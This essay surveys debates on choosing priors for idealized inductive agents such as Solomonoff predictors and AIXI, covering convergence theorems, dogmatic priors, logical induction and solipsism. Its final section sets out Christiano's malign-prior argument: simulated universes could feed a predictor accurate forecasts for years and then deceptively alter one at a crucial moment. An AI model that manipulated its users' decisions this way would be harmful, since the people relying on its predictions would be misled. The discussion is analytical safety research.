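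David Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that the guarantees exist but denies that they solve Hume's problem. He points out that meta-induction still scores no better than guessing when averaged over all possible sequences. Its advantage is in direct comparisons between methods. Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, and method A beats method B by one point in nine of them but loses by nine points in the tenth. Their expected scores are equal, but B never falls more than one point behind A. In standard Bayesian decision theory only expected scores matter, so this is no reason to prefer B. Wolpert adds that the guarantees are weak for real science, where researchers compare few theories and don't revise them after every observation.

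Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that averaging over all sequences amounts to adopting the uniform prior. That prior gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, even though there are uncountably many of them. Schurz sees no reason to rule these sequences out from the start, since they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance. He admits that in the short run, meta-induction incurs a small loss in return for protection against large ones.

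Schurz seems right that an agent can have this protection without choosing a prior, but Wolpert also seems right that the theorem doesn't show that the agent should want the protection. A program that used meta-induction would still have a lot built in, because somebody would have to give it a weighting rule and some methods to track.

### Judging a prior by its accuracy

All the defences so far try to give the agent reasons it could appreciate for itself. Reliabilists think the agent doesn't need such reasons. They hold that a belief is justified by its tendency to be true in situations like the believer's, whether or not the believer can prove it. Bob Beddor extends this view to priors in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*.

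Probabilities aren't simply true or false, so Beddor measures their accuracy. One standard measure is the Brier score, which can be written as 1 − (t − c)². Here c is the probability you give to a claim, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Beddor then averages the accuracy over the relevantly similar situations. Suppose there are two, one rainy and one sunny, and the claim is that it's raining:

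| Probability of rain | Score if rainy | Score if sunny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A prior is justified only if its average is high enough. Beddor suggests setting the threshold at the highest average the agent can reach, which takes the limits of the agent's mind into account.

This distinguishes between the two minds, even though each approves of its own prior. Beddor imagines Ira, who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green the more green emeralds he sees. In a world like ours, Ira's prior scores badly, so it is unjustified even if he is satisfied with it.

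Beddor also proves that the best possible prior spreads its probability evenly over the worlds relevantly similar to ours and assigns none to any others. The uniform prior that made learning impossible is different because it covers every possible sequence of inputs. If induction works in all the worlds similar to ours, Beddor's prior supports induction.

The obvious objection is that a demon could change whether a prior is reliable. If a helpful demon made Ira's predictions come true, in his world and in all the nearby ones, his strange prior would be reliable. Somebody who reasons exactly as we do would have an unreliable prior if an evil demon deceived them, though it is hard to see what they did wrong. Beddor mentions that you could accept these verdicts and excuse the deceived person, or judge priors by how they perform in normal conditions, which contain no demons. He doesn't choose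 between these replies.

Reliabilism defines what makes a prior good, but somebody building an agent can't use that definition to find a good prior without knowing which worlds are similar to their own, and they would have to learn that by induction. An anti-inductive designer who used the same definition would pick an anti-inductive prior. Reliabilism can explain why one of the two designers is right, but it can't help them find out which one.

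### Where a prior came from

An agent that learns how it got its prior may have a reason to change it. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) asks what an agent can consistently believe about the origin of its prior. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he imagines that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. If you found out, you would probably want to reverse the change.

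To make this precise, Hanson imagines an earlier version of the agent that doesn't yet know which prior it will get. He calls its probabilities a pre-prior, q, and proposes a condition he calls pre-rationality:

q(E | the agent receives prior p) = p(E), for any event E

The agent should treat receiving its prior as evidence, so a prior that favours E should be a sign that E is more likely.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example from Wei Dai in which this fails. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. The programmer's flip is independent of every other coin, so the robot's pre-prior should give the next coin the same chance of heads whichever prior the robot received. Pre-rationality would require that chance to be 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other. The robot can obey the laws of probability,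 but it can't satisfy Hanson's condition if it knows how it was made.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite because they started with different priors. Each must believe that their own prior is connected with the real size of the universe in a way the other's isn't. That is hard to believe if the priors came from genes, because both astronomers got theirs by the same process of inheritance. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. If you inherited a gene for optimism, his condition gives you a reason to correct for whatever sets you apart from the rest of your species.

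This conflicts with Yudkowsky's position. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes him as holding that a bias in the process that created your prior isn't enough reason to give the prior up, since no prior comes from an endless chain of unbiased steps.

A commenter on Wei Dai's discussion offered a case that supports Yudkowsky. A lottery gives a kit for building an AI to Riana, who is sensible, and her AI believes that each lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. If the kit had gone to Sally, who is superstitious, her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows this and thinks that Sally's AI would have been mistaken. That seems reasonable, but Hanson accepted that it violates his condition. He said he mainly wanted to show that sensible people who regard each other as sensible can't explain their disagreements by appealing to different priors.

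Hanson's argument is more convincing when the alternatives are equally good, as with the coin flip or the genes of two siblings, than when the agent has good reason to think one process was better than another. Wei Dai also complained that the condition doesn't tell an agent how to repair a prior that violates it. Hanson replied that a complete procedure for becoming rational was too much to ask all at once, and that he was adding one constraint to a growing collection. To apply the constraint, an agent would need a pre-prior to compare with its prior, and it couldn't derive the pre-prior from the prior it was checking.

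## Whether experience corrects a badly chosen prior

If experience eventually corrects a bad prior, it matters much less where the prior came from. Those who think an agent needs very little built in usually rely on this correction. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that a learner could start out almost certain that its inputs have no pattern and still change its mind. Others think some bad priors last as long as the agent does. Both sides have theorems, and they disagree mostly about what the theorems don't cover.

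### The case that it does

Suppose the shortest program that produces an agent's inputs is 100 bits long on one universal machine, and a second machine needs a 300-bit interpreter to run it. The shortest program on the second machine is then at most 400 bits long, so the starting weight of the true program could fall from 2^-100 to 2^-400.

This enormous drop has little effect on the agent's predictions in the long run. As in the sunrise example, each error more than doubles the weight of the true program, so its starting weight limits the number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a Solomonoff predictor makes at most K errors on a sequence whose shortest program is K bits long. Changing the machine raises the limit from 100 errors to 400, which over a million bits is still at most one error in 2,500.

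A similar limit holds when the data are noisy. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) compares the Solomonoff prior with a rival predictor by their total surprise, where an event that a predictor gave probability 1/2 adds one bit and an event it gave probability 1/1,024 adds ten. The Solomonoff predictor's total exceeds the rival's by less than the length of the program needed to run the rival. If a 200-bit program forecasts the weather well, the Solomonoff predictor's total exceeds that program's by less than 200 bits, however many days they both forecast.

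This is why Yudkowsky thought the prior assumed so little. When Wei Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, asked how an AI should deal with uncertainty if it couldn't use a universal prior, Yudkowsky replied that the prior is meant to do as well as any computable set of probabilities you could come up with, not to assume that the universe is computable. These include the probabilities of somebody who believes the universe is uncomputable.

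There is also reason to expect agents with different priors to end up agreeing. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Ann is 99% sure that it favours heads, and Bob is 99% sure that it favours tails. Each head multiplies the odds that it favours heads by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Once they have seen six more heads than tails, Ann's odds are about 53 million to 1 and Bob's are about 5,400 to 1, so both are almost certain that the coin favours heads. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, each gives probability 1 to their predictions converging as evidence accumulates.

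Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition, because the universal machine that defines each one can run the other's programs. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's use of the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory.

### Grue and the choice of language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in a 1955 book to show how much depends on the language you start with. An emerald is grue if somebody has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is therefore both green and grue. But the next one will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

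Whether grue seems more complicated than green depends on which words you start with. Suppose you had grown up with grue and its counterpart, bleen, which means "blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed". Green would then seem more complicated, because you would have to define it as "grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed".

The same thing happens with universal machines. Suppose an agent has seen ten 0s. One program prints 0s forever, and another prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. On an ordinary machine they might be 10 and 25 bits long, which makes the first 2^15, or 32,768, times as probable as the second. On a machine that has "switch after ten" among its basic instructions, those lengths could be reversed. An agent using that machine would be almost certain that the next bit is a 1.

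If the next bit is a 0, the agent drops the second program immediately. But it might then favour a program that switches after eleven 0s, and after that one that switches after twelve. On this machine the shortest program for endless 0s is 25 bits long, so the agent can make at most 25 such errors. That limit is useful if the agent will see a million bits, but not if it will see only twenty. On a different choice of machine, the shortest program for endless 0s could be a million bits long. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem guarantees nothing if the shortest program is longer than the sequence the agent will see.

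A defender of the Solomonoff prior therefore needs a reason to prefer ordinary machines. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, imagines a language in which you can describe fairies briefly and everything else only at great length. Such a language would make fairies very probable before you had any evidence. Ideally, we would use a language whose basic terms match the real divisions in nature, but we don't know that language, and finding it is one of the main aims of science. If rationality required us to start with it, we would already need to know much of what we are trying to find out.

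Pruss proposes using a language that suits human beings as communicators, because human nature may require us to trust human nature to some extent, and because a good God who loves the truth would have made us trustworthy. Someone who rejects the second reason could appeal to natural selection instead, as Yudkowsky did in defending the use of a mind to examine itself. Either way, the defence relies on beliefs about where our language came from, not on a proof that the choice of language makes no difference.

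Others have looked for a choice that favours nobody's language. Leike and Hutter describe three ideas:

- Markus Müller looked for natural machines by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another. He hoped this would lead to a stable set of weights for the machines, but he proved that no such set exists.
- You could require the machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine.
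- You could also require the reference machine to have a short interpreter on the chosen machine.

The last two only move the problem, because somebody still has to choose the reference machine.

Averaging over all the machines still leaves a choice of weights, and Young proves that a weighted average of Solomonoff priors is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine. But the averaged prior can learn from a collection of separate examples. If the weights give 1/1,024 to the process that generates a set of documents, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the process by less than ten bits, regardless of the number of documents. Young shows that learning from the documents amounts to switching to a more suitable machine.

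Genewein and colleagues suggest a similar remedy. They concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and propose collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. This seems a sensible way to avoid grue-like languages, but it works only if the original language isn't so bad that the agent would need more data than it can get.

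### Priors that an agent can compute

The theorems about errors and convergence apply to Solomonoff priors, which no computer can calculate. The usual answer is that a real agent would use a computable approximation, but the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this answer undermines the appeal to convergence.

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can therefore differ on which events have probability zero, in which case they no longer meet the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

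An agent that predicts with Laplace's rule of succession never learns the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. A second agent gives 99.9% of its initial probability to Laplace's rule and 0.1% to endless alternation. After 20 alternating bits, the second agent is about 99.97% sure that the alternation will continue forever, while the first still gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 and endless alternation a probability of zero. The agents started out almost identical and saw the same evidence, but they now disagree almost completely about the long-run future, and more alternating bits will widen the gap.

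Laplace's rule is crude, but no improvement removes the problem entirely. One prior dominates another if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other does. This property lets the Solomonoff prior predict about as well as competing priors in the long run. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states that no prior whose values a program can calculate to any desired accuracy dominates every computable prior.

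Neth concludes that you can't use both of the standard replies. The first is that the choice of machine doesn't matter because all Solomonoff priors converge, but no agent can run those priors. The second is that an agent can run an approximation, but then convergence is no longer guaranteed. You could insist that every approximation has the same blind spots, but that would rule out some computable patterns from the start, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid.

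One reply is that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one, and the approximation is just a tool for calculating with it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. This doubt seems justified, at least from a designer's point of view, because two agents that run different programs will make different predictions even if their designers had the same ideal in mind.

Still, the dilemma shows only that convergence can fail. If both approximations give some probability to the pattern the world actually follows, both will learn it. The people who design the approximations choose whether to give that pattern any probability.

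### Whether logical induction escapes the dilemma

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that is computable yet comes to dominate the Solomonoff prior. The method was designed for uncertainty about mathematics, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7, but it can also predict observations.

The method treats probabilities as prices. Each day, a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Hypothetical traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). The program is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

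A logical inductor can recover from errors that would trap an ordinary Bayesian, who can never raise a probability from zero. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps falling towards zero although nothing has disproved it. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 but collects more and more shares, each of which might pay $1. Since a logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited profits of this kind, the price has to stop falling before it reaches zero.

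If the program runs forever, its probabilities converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probabilities dominate the Solomonoff prior. But these limits aren't computable, and although the program gets closer to them, it can never compute how close it is.

An agent that uses a logical inductor has to make each prediction on a particular day, from the prices the inductor has produced so far. This makes the agent a computable predictor, and like any other, it fails to learn some sequence. The inductor's traders can't exploit this failure, because computing the sequence means running the inductor, which takes longer than they are allowed. So the inductor can fully meet its own standard, which is that no such trader can exploit it, even though the agent never learns the sequence.

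The standard also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. *Logical Induction* gives the example of replacing an inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros. The result is still a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the standard. You could even replace its prices for the first million days with nonsense, and an agent that lived for a million days would never have a sensible belief. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method "ultimately impractical", partly because their bounds on how quickly it converges are poor.

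Logical induction therefore avoids part of Neth's dilemma. It shows that a computable agent can be sure of eventually correcting many bad beliefs, but not how long the corrections will take.

### A prior that prevents its own correction

So far the agent has only made predictions, and it sees the next bit whatever it guessed. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can therefore last indefinitely, even in AIXI, which has unlimited computing power.

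They assume that each reward is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that says what to do after every possible history of actions and observations, and its value is the average reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Take any ordinary universal prior over environments and call it ξ.
2. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish.
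3. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts paying a reward of 0 and continues forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
4. Mix the two to get a new prior, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

The new prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ. The two weights don't add up to one, but only their ratio matters, so they can be rescaled to 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. If ε is 0.01, the agent begins about 99% sure that disobeying π leads to hell.

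While the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, so updating leaves their weights unchanged. After a million steps of obedience, the agent is still about 99% sure. Only disobeying could test the belief. Suppose π has an expected value of 0.3:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of obeying | Value of disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν (disobedience leads to hell) | 0.9901 | 0.3 | 0 |
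| ξ (the ordinary prior) | 0.0099 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | at most 0.0099 |

The agent obeys as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01. Below that level, it has so little to lose that disobeying may be worth the risk.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, the agent averages 1/3, while guessing at random would average 1/2. The agent can still learn the pattern, so it may know what the next bit will be, but it announces the wrong bit because it expects hell if it announces the right one.

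This doesn't contradict the limit on errors, because AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it never takes. The dogmatic prior can also be close to an ordinary one by the standards of the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. That difference would cause a predictor to make at most about seven extra errors, but it can determine everything an agent ever does.

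The result is stronger for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps, which Leike and Hutter call a finite lifetime. For any policy, there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal one. This is because only finitely many histories can occur within the lifetime, and the policy has positive expected value after each of them under the original prior ξ. You can therefore choose an ε smaller than all of these values, so the agent never has a reason to deviate from the policy.

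A prior can have the same effect as a built-in rule. One designer could give an agent the rule "never give money to strangers". Another could leave the rule out and choose a universal prior under which giving money to strangers almost certainly leads to hell. The two agents would behave identically, but the second designer could truthfully say that the agent only updates on evidence and maximizes expected reward. A different prior could make the agent give money to every stranger who asks.

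Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes the agent indifferent to everything. Suppose each action is a 0 or a 1 and the agent will act m times. On their machine, every program begins with m bits that determine which of the agent's actions are flipped before reaching the environment. The prior treats all patterns of flips as equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how its program breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, partly because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

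These results weaken the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But this score weights environments by the same prior that AIXI uses to choose its actions. If you score it with a different universal prior, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Under a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

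### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

AIXI tries something new whenever it expects the information to be useful enough, so it settles automatically how much to explore, as Genewein and colleagues say. But it judges usefulness by its current beliefs, and with a dogmatic prior it is already almost certain that exploring would be a disaster.

A designer can add a rule that forces the agent to explore, as in Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter discuss. Over time, BayesExp's average performance approaches the best it could achieve from the situations it finds itself in, whichever universal machine it uses. If it wrongly expects hell, exploration will eventually correct that expectation.

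The fear might be justified. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, a situation with low rewards and no way out, because no agent could do much better from there.

Traps also strengthen Wei Dai's objection that an agent can lose everything through a single error. Suppose an agent will misjudge at most 25 kinds of berry in its life. If the first one it misjudges is deadly, the limit is true but useless. The theorem limits only the number of errors, so the same limit can hold for an agent that makes 25 minor errors and for one that is destroyed by its first.

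Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally without a special rule. The agent must always be able to return to any situation it leaves, and it must keep giving weight to an ever more distant future. Much of the disagreement about whether experience corrects a bad prior therefore depends on whether mistakes are reversible. If they are, an agent can discover that its prior was wrong and still recover. In a world with deadly berries, it needs a good enough prior or rule before it eats anything.

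### Missing probability

Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more. A Solomonoff prior has to include them because no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities for the next bit can therefore add up to less than one, for example 0.6 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1, with 0.1 missing. Experience also doesn't determine how the agent should treat this missing probability.

Researchers have often treated the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, because death would end its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating it as ignorance is just as natural. On this reading, some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the inputs.

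How the agent treats missing probability can change what it does. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives 2 but leaves half the probability missing each time. Rewards count for half on the first step, a quarter on the second, and so on. The standard approach treats missing probability as death, with no further rewards. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating it as ignorance and cautiously assuming the worst possible continuation, which here gives 1 at every step because the only rewards are 1 and 2. Solomonoff proposed a third option, which is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the rest.

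| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignore and scale up | 1 | 2 |

Of these two policies, the agent prefers action 1 if it treats missing probability as death, and action 2 otherwise. If a reward of 0 were possible, assuming the worst would give the same values as assuming death. Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, so a designer who treats missing probability as ignorance still has to choose a rule for acting on it.

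Treating missing probability as death, with a reward of 0, gives the agent a reason to seek death if every other reward is negative. Adding the same amount to those other rewards, so that they all become positive, removes this reason, even though nothing about the environment has changed.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. An agent would also find it hard to check whether the two match, because it only observes the times when its inputs continued.

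## Whether an agent needs a rule against solipsism

Experience may not be enough to rule out solipsism, and Konrad thought an agent needs something hard-coded to do it. One answer is that a preference for simple hypotheses already makes solipsism improbable. Critics reply that a Solomonoff-type agent models only its inputs, so it is a solipsist from the start. Some philosophers think we may simply assume that the outside world exists. A small degree of belief in solipsism may also be harmless.

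### How a short program can describe a large world

The Solomonoff prior compares hypotheses by the length of their programs. A program that produces the agent's inputs by simulating an outside world needs the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer that locates the agent's camera in that world. A solipsist could use a program that just lists the inputs.

Suppose the laws, starting conditions and pointer take 5,000 bits to write in some ordinary programming language. Some inputs depend on chance, so suppose the program also needs 0.4 extra bits for each bit of input. The list needs one full bit for each bit of input.

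| Bits of input | World program | List |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 405,000 | 1,000,000 |

At first the list is shorter than the world program. After a million bits, which a camera can produce in under a second, the world program is 595,000 bits shorter and has 2^595,000 times the weight.

A cleverer solipsist would use a program that computes only what the agent sees, like a video game that draws only the room you are in. But if you leave a cup of tea in a cupboard and come back an hour later, the tea is cold. To get this right, the program has to store the cup and work out how the tea cools while nobody is looking. It therefore still models something unseen, and it needs extra code to decide what it can safely skip.

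*Belief in the Implied Invisible* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes a similar argument about a photon sent into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon can never affect us again after a certain time. Yudkowsky thinks it still exists after that. We believe the equations that describe light because they have passed many tests, and those equations imply that the photon still exists. A law that deleted photons once they were out of reach would make the program longer.

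He calls this "belief in the implied invisible." If you believed for no reason that the photon had hit a speck of dust, that would be belief in an "additional invisible," which takes extra bits to describe.

On this view, size alone does not make a model of the universe more complex. Once a program describes how matter behaves, simulating another billion galaxies takes more memory but no more code. Yudkowsky points out that the universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a version of Occam's razor that penalized size would have repeatedly misled us. He makes an exception for models that need the exact position of every particle to make their predictions, because those positions lengthen the program.

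A commenter objected that the program also has to specify where the observer is. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so locating the observer could take a huge amount of data. Another commenter replied that the pointer needs only enough detail to fix the next observation, and can leave out details such as undiscovered mineral deposits. The solipsist doesn't save much here, because any information about our branch that reaches the camera also has to be in the list.

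The argument is weaker for a computable agent, since no computer we could build would have time to simulate the universe from the beginning. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 post by Hutter's co-author Cole Wyeth, noted that limiting how long hypotheses can run will usually exclude our universe. The agent has to use approximate models of rooms, people and weather instead. These still describe things outside the agent, but a prior that heavily penalizes computing time could favour models that leave out most of those things.

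### Starting from the observer

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2017) tries to start without assuming an outside world. Müller represents an observer as a string of bits that contains all its memories and current observations, whether or not it is conscious of them. The only law is that a Solomonoff-type prior gives the probability of the next bit. Müller treats these probabilities as real chances, not as the observer's beliefs. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling even if it cannot believe anything.

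Müller calls this foundation "solipsistic", but proves that an outside world can appear from it. Take any world in which a program can compute the probabilities of the observer's inputs, and call those probabilities μ. Then

P{ P(next bit | bits so far) → μ(next bit | bits so far) } ≥ 2^-K(μ)

Here P is Müller's law, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. If that program is 20 bits long, there is at least a one in a million chance that μ will become an accurate guide to what the observer sees in the long run. The proof has three steps:

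1. If the bits really came from μ, a Solomonoff predictor's probabilities would converge to μ's with probability 1.
2. Müller's law gives every string at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it.
3. The sequences on which the predictor converges have a total probability of 1 under μ, so they have at least 2^-K(μ) under Müller's law.

When this happens, the observer can predict its inputs by imagining the computation that generates μ. This computation starts in a simple state and grows more complicated, and the observer's bits are only a small part of it. Müller suggests that the observer would call the computation the universe and its starting state the Big Bang. An updated account, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), presents this as an answer to the most serious problem for idealism, the view that minds or observers are more basic than matter. The problem is to explain why there seems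 to be a lawlike world, which older idealists struggled to do.

The theorem has a gap, because Müller doesn't know whether the observer's probabilities are certain to converge to those of some computable world.

A world that appears to one observer might still contain nobody else. Suppose Alice sees her friend Bob in her world. That world gives probabilities for what will happen to Bob's brain, while Müller's law gives probabilities for what Bob will actually experience. Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watching the sunrise while Bob probably experiences something else. Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge as Bob takes in more information. They are already close if Bob's state is much more complex than the shortest program for what happens to Bob in Alice's world.

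Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, uses this result to answer the charge of solipsism, but also describes a case in which what you see happen to someone differs from what that person probably experiences. You are running a simulation with intelligent inhabitants, and you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of one of them, Charlie. The Charlie on your screen is astonished, but Charlie will probably experience an ordinary day without a rabbit, because the simulation's original laws are still the best explanation of everything in Charlie's memory.

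In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), Müller debates these ideas with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in a physical world. McQueen asks what the theory's probabilities refer to. If a self jumps from one state to the next, then whenever Bob makes an unlikely jump, Alice is left talking to a body that nobody inhabits. If there are only states and no selves, nothing seems to connect one state with the next, since the strings of bits aren't located in space or time. Müller replies that you can use the theory to work out what to expect without defining a self, much as physicists use quantum theory to predict measurements although they disagree about what its probabilities mean.

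Müller and McQueen also disagree about Boltzmann brains, brains that form from random fluctuations, with false memories. Some cosmological theories predict far more of these than ordinary brains. Müller thinks you should still expect an ordinary day, because that would continue the patterns in your memory. McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain's state might contain signs of the chaos around it, just as an insect's nervous system might register the edge of the table. Müller answers that the chaos would be almost completely unrelated to the brain's state, so the brain's next inputs would have no short description.

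You can accept the theorem without accepting Müller's view of reality. It shows that an observer whose inputs follow a simplicity prior can end up predicting as if there were a shared world. But Müller has to assume this prior, and no world would appear if every bit were a fair coin toss. The theorem also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to refute solipsism, because Müller thinks the physical world is a useful way to predict experience and isn't fundamental.

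### Models of inputs and models of a world

The forum post *Solomonoff's solipsism* argues that under Solomonoff induction "the probability that solipsism is not true is zero". Its reason is that each hypothesis is a single sequence of states, in which every state has one successor, and so cannot include anyone else.

Commenters replied that this confuses a model with its predictions. A model can include laws of physics, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with a particular sensor, even though its only output is the sensor's signal. One commenter described a hypothesis in which the universe lasts forever but the inputs will soon stop because the camera is about to break.

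The replies are right that the programs can contain worlds, but the prior gives probabilities only to sequences of inputs. If one program simulates a planet and another produces the same bits without simulating one, both add weight to the same prediction. The prediction doesn't depend on which program describes what really exists, so the framework is neutral about solipsism.

This neutrality is not a problem for an agent that cares only about its own rewards. AIXI never has to decide whether the people it seems to meet exist. Their existence does matter in Yudkowsky's example of sending a spaceship to found a colony so far away that the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from coming back. You would do this for the colonists' sake only if you thought they would go on existing. For an agent to care about the colonists, somebody would have to program it to find them in its models.

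AIXI also separates itself from its environment, which receives AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. The environment could contain a computer that looks exactly like the one running AIXI, but AIXI's actions would still come from outside the environment. AIXI would have to treat the resemblance as a coincidence.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents have a prior over whole universes that contain the agent, and they predict their own actions as well as their inputs. An agent can then use what it learns about itself as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Under the classical theory, an agent defects if it treats its choice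 as independent of the other agent's choice. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

A simplicity prior also makes other agents likely to resemble you. If describing you takes 1,000 bits, describing a second, unrelated agent might take another 1,000, while describing a near-copy might take only 50. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment. This doesn't prove that other agents exist, since leaving them out could save even those 50 bits. The best reason to expect them is that simple laws which can produce one agent will often produce more.

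This work doesn't yet provide a computable agent. It relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. No program can compute all of the oracle's answers.

### Worlds that simulate ours

A simplicity prior could favour an outside world, but the wrong one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose you use the prior to predict what someone will type next. One program simulates our universe and locates that person. Another simulates a simpler universe whose inhabitants have evolved, built computers and begun to simulate ours. The second program could be shorter, because the inhabitants find the person and its code doesn't have to.

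The simulators might do this to gain influence. If people in our universe made important decisions using the prior, the simulators could predict correctly for years and then change a prediction at a crucial moment. The program wouldn't need extra code for the switch, because the simulators would decide on it themselves.

The post estimates how simple such a universe could be using Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few rules. Specifying the rules, a starting pattern and a place to read the output might take about 16 bytes, though the post allows for 10 to 1,000. By comparison, it estimates that an agent making such a decision would already have at least a million bytes of information about its situation.

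One objection is that simulating another universe accurately might take more computing power than the influence is worth. Another is that simulators with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence. The post replies that some universes may have plenty of computing power, and that one simple universe could have most of the influence over a given decision.

Wyeth was at first unconvinced because he thought that if a good prior gives serious weight to the possibility that we are in a simulation, we should too, and nobody has attacked us. He changed his mind partly because the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for the fact that a computer is making the predictions. Under this prior, the inputs could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, but we know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it.

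The program for our universe needs bits to pick out a sensor attached to something that makes predictions. The simulation hypothesis avoids most of these bits if the simulators care only about decision makers, because they have already done most of the selection. Suppose it takes 600 bits to pick out the predictor in our universe but only 400 to describe the laws of the simulators' universe. If everything else takes the same number of bits, the simulation hypothesis is 200 bits shorter.

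Wyeth, however, guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The simulators would have to evolve fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis would also lose probability each time they didn't interfere at an important moment.

A rule against solipsism wouldn't help an agent with this problem, because the simulators are part of an outside world. Wyeth's diagnosis suggests that the agent needs a prior that takes into account that it is running on a computer.

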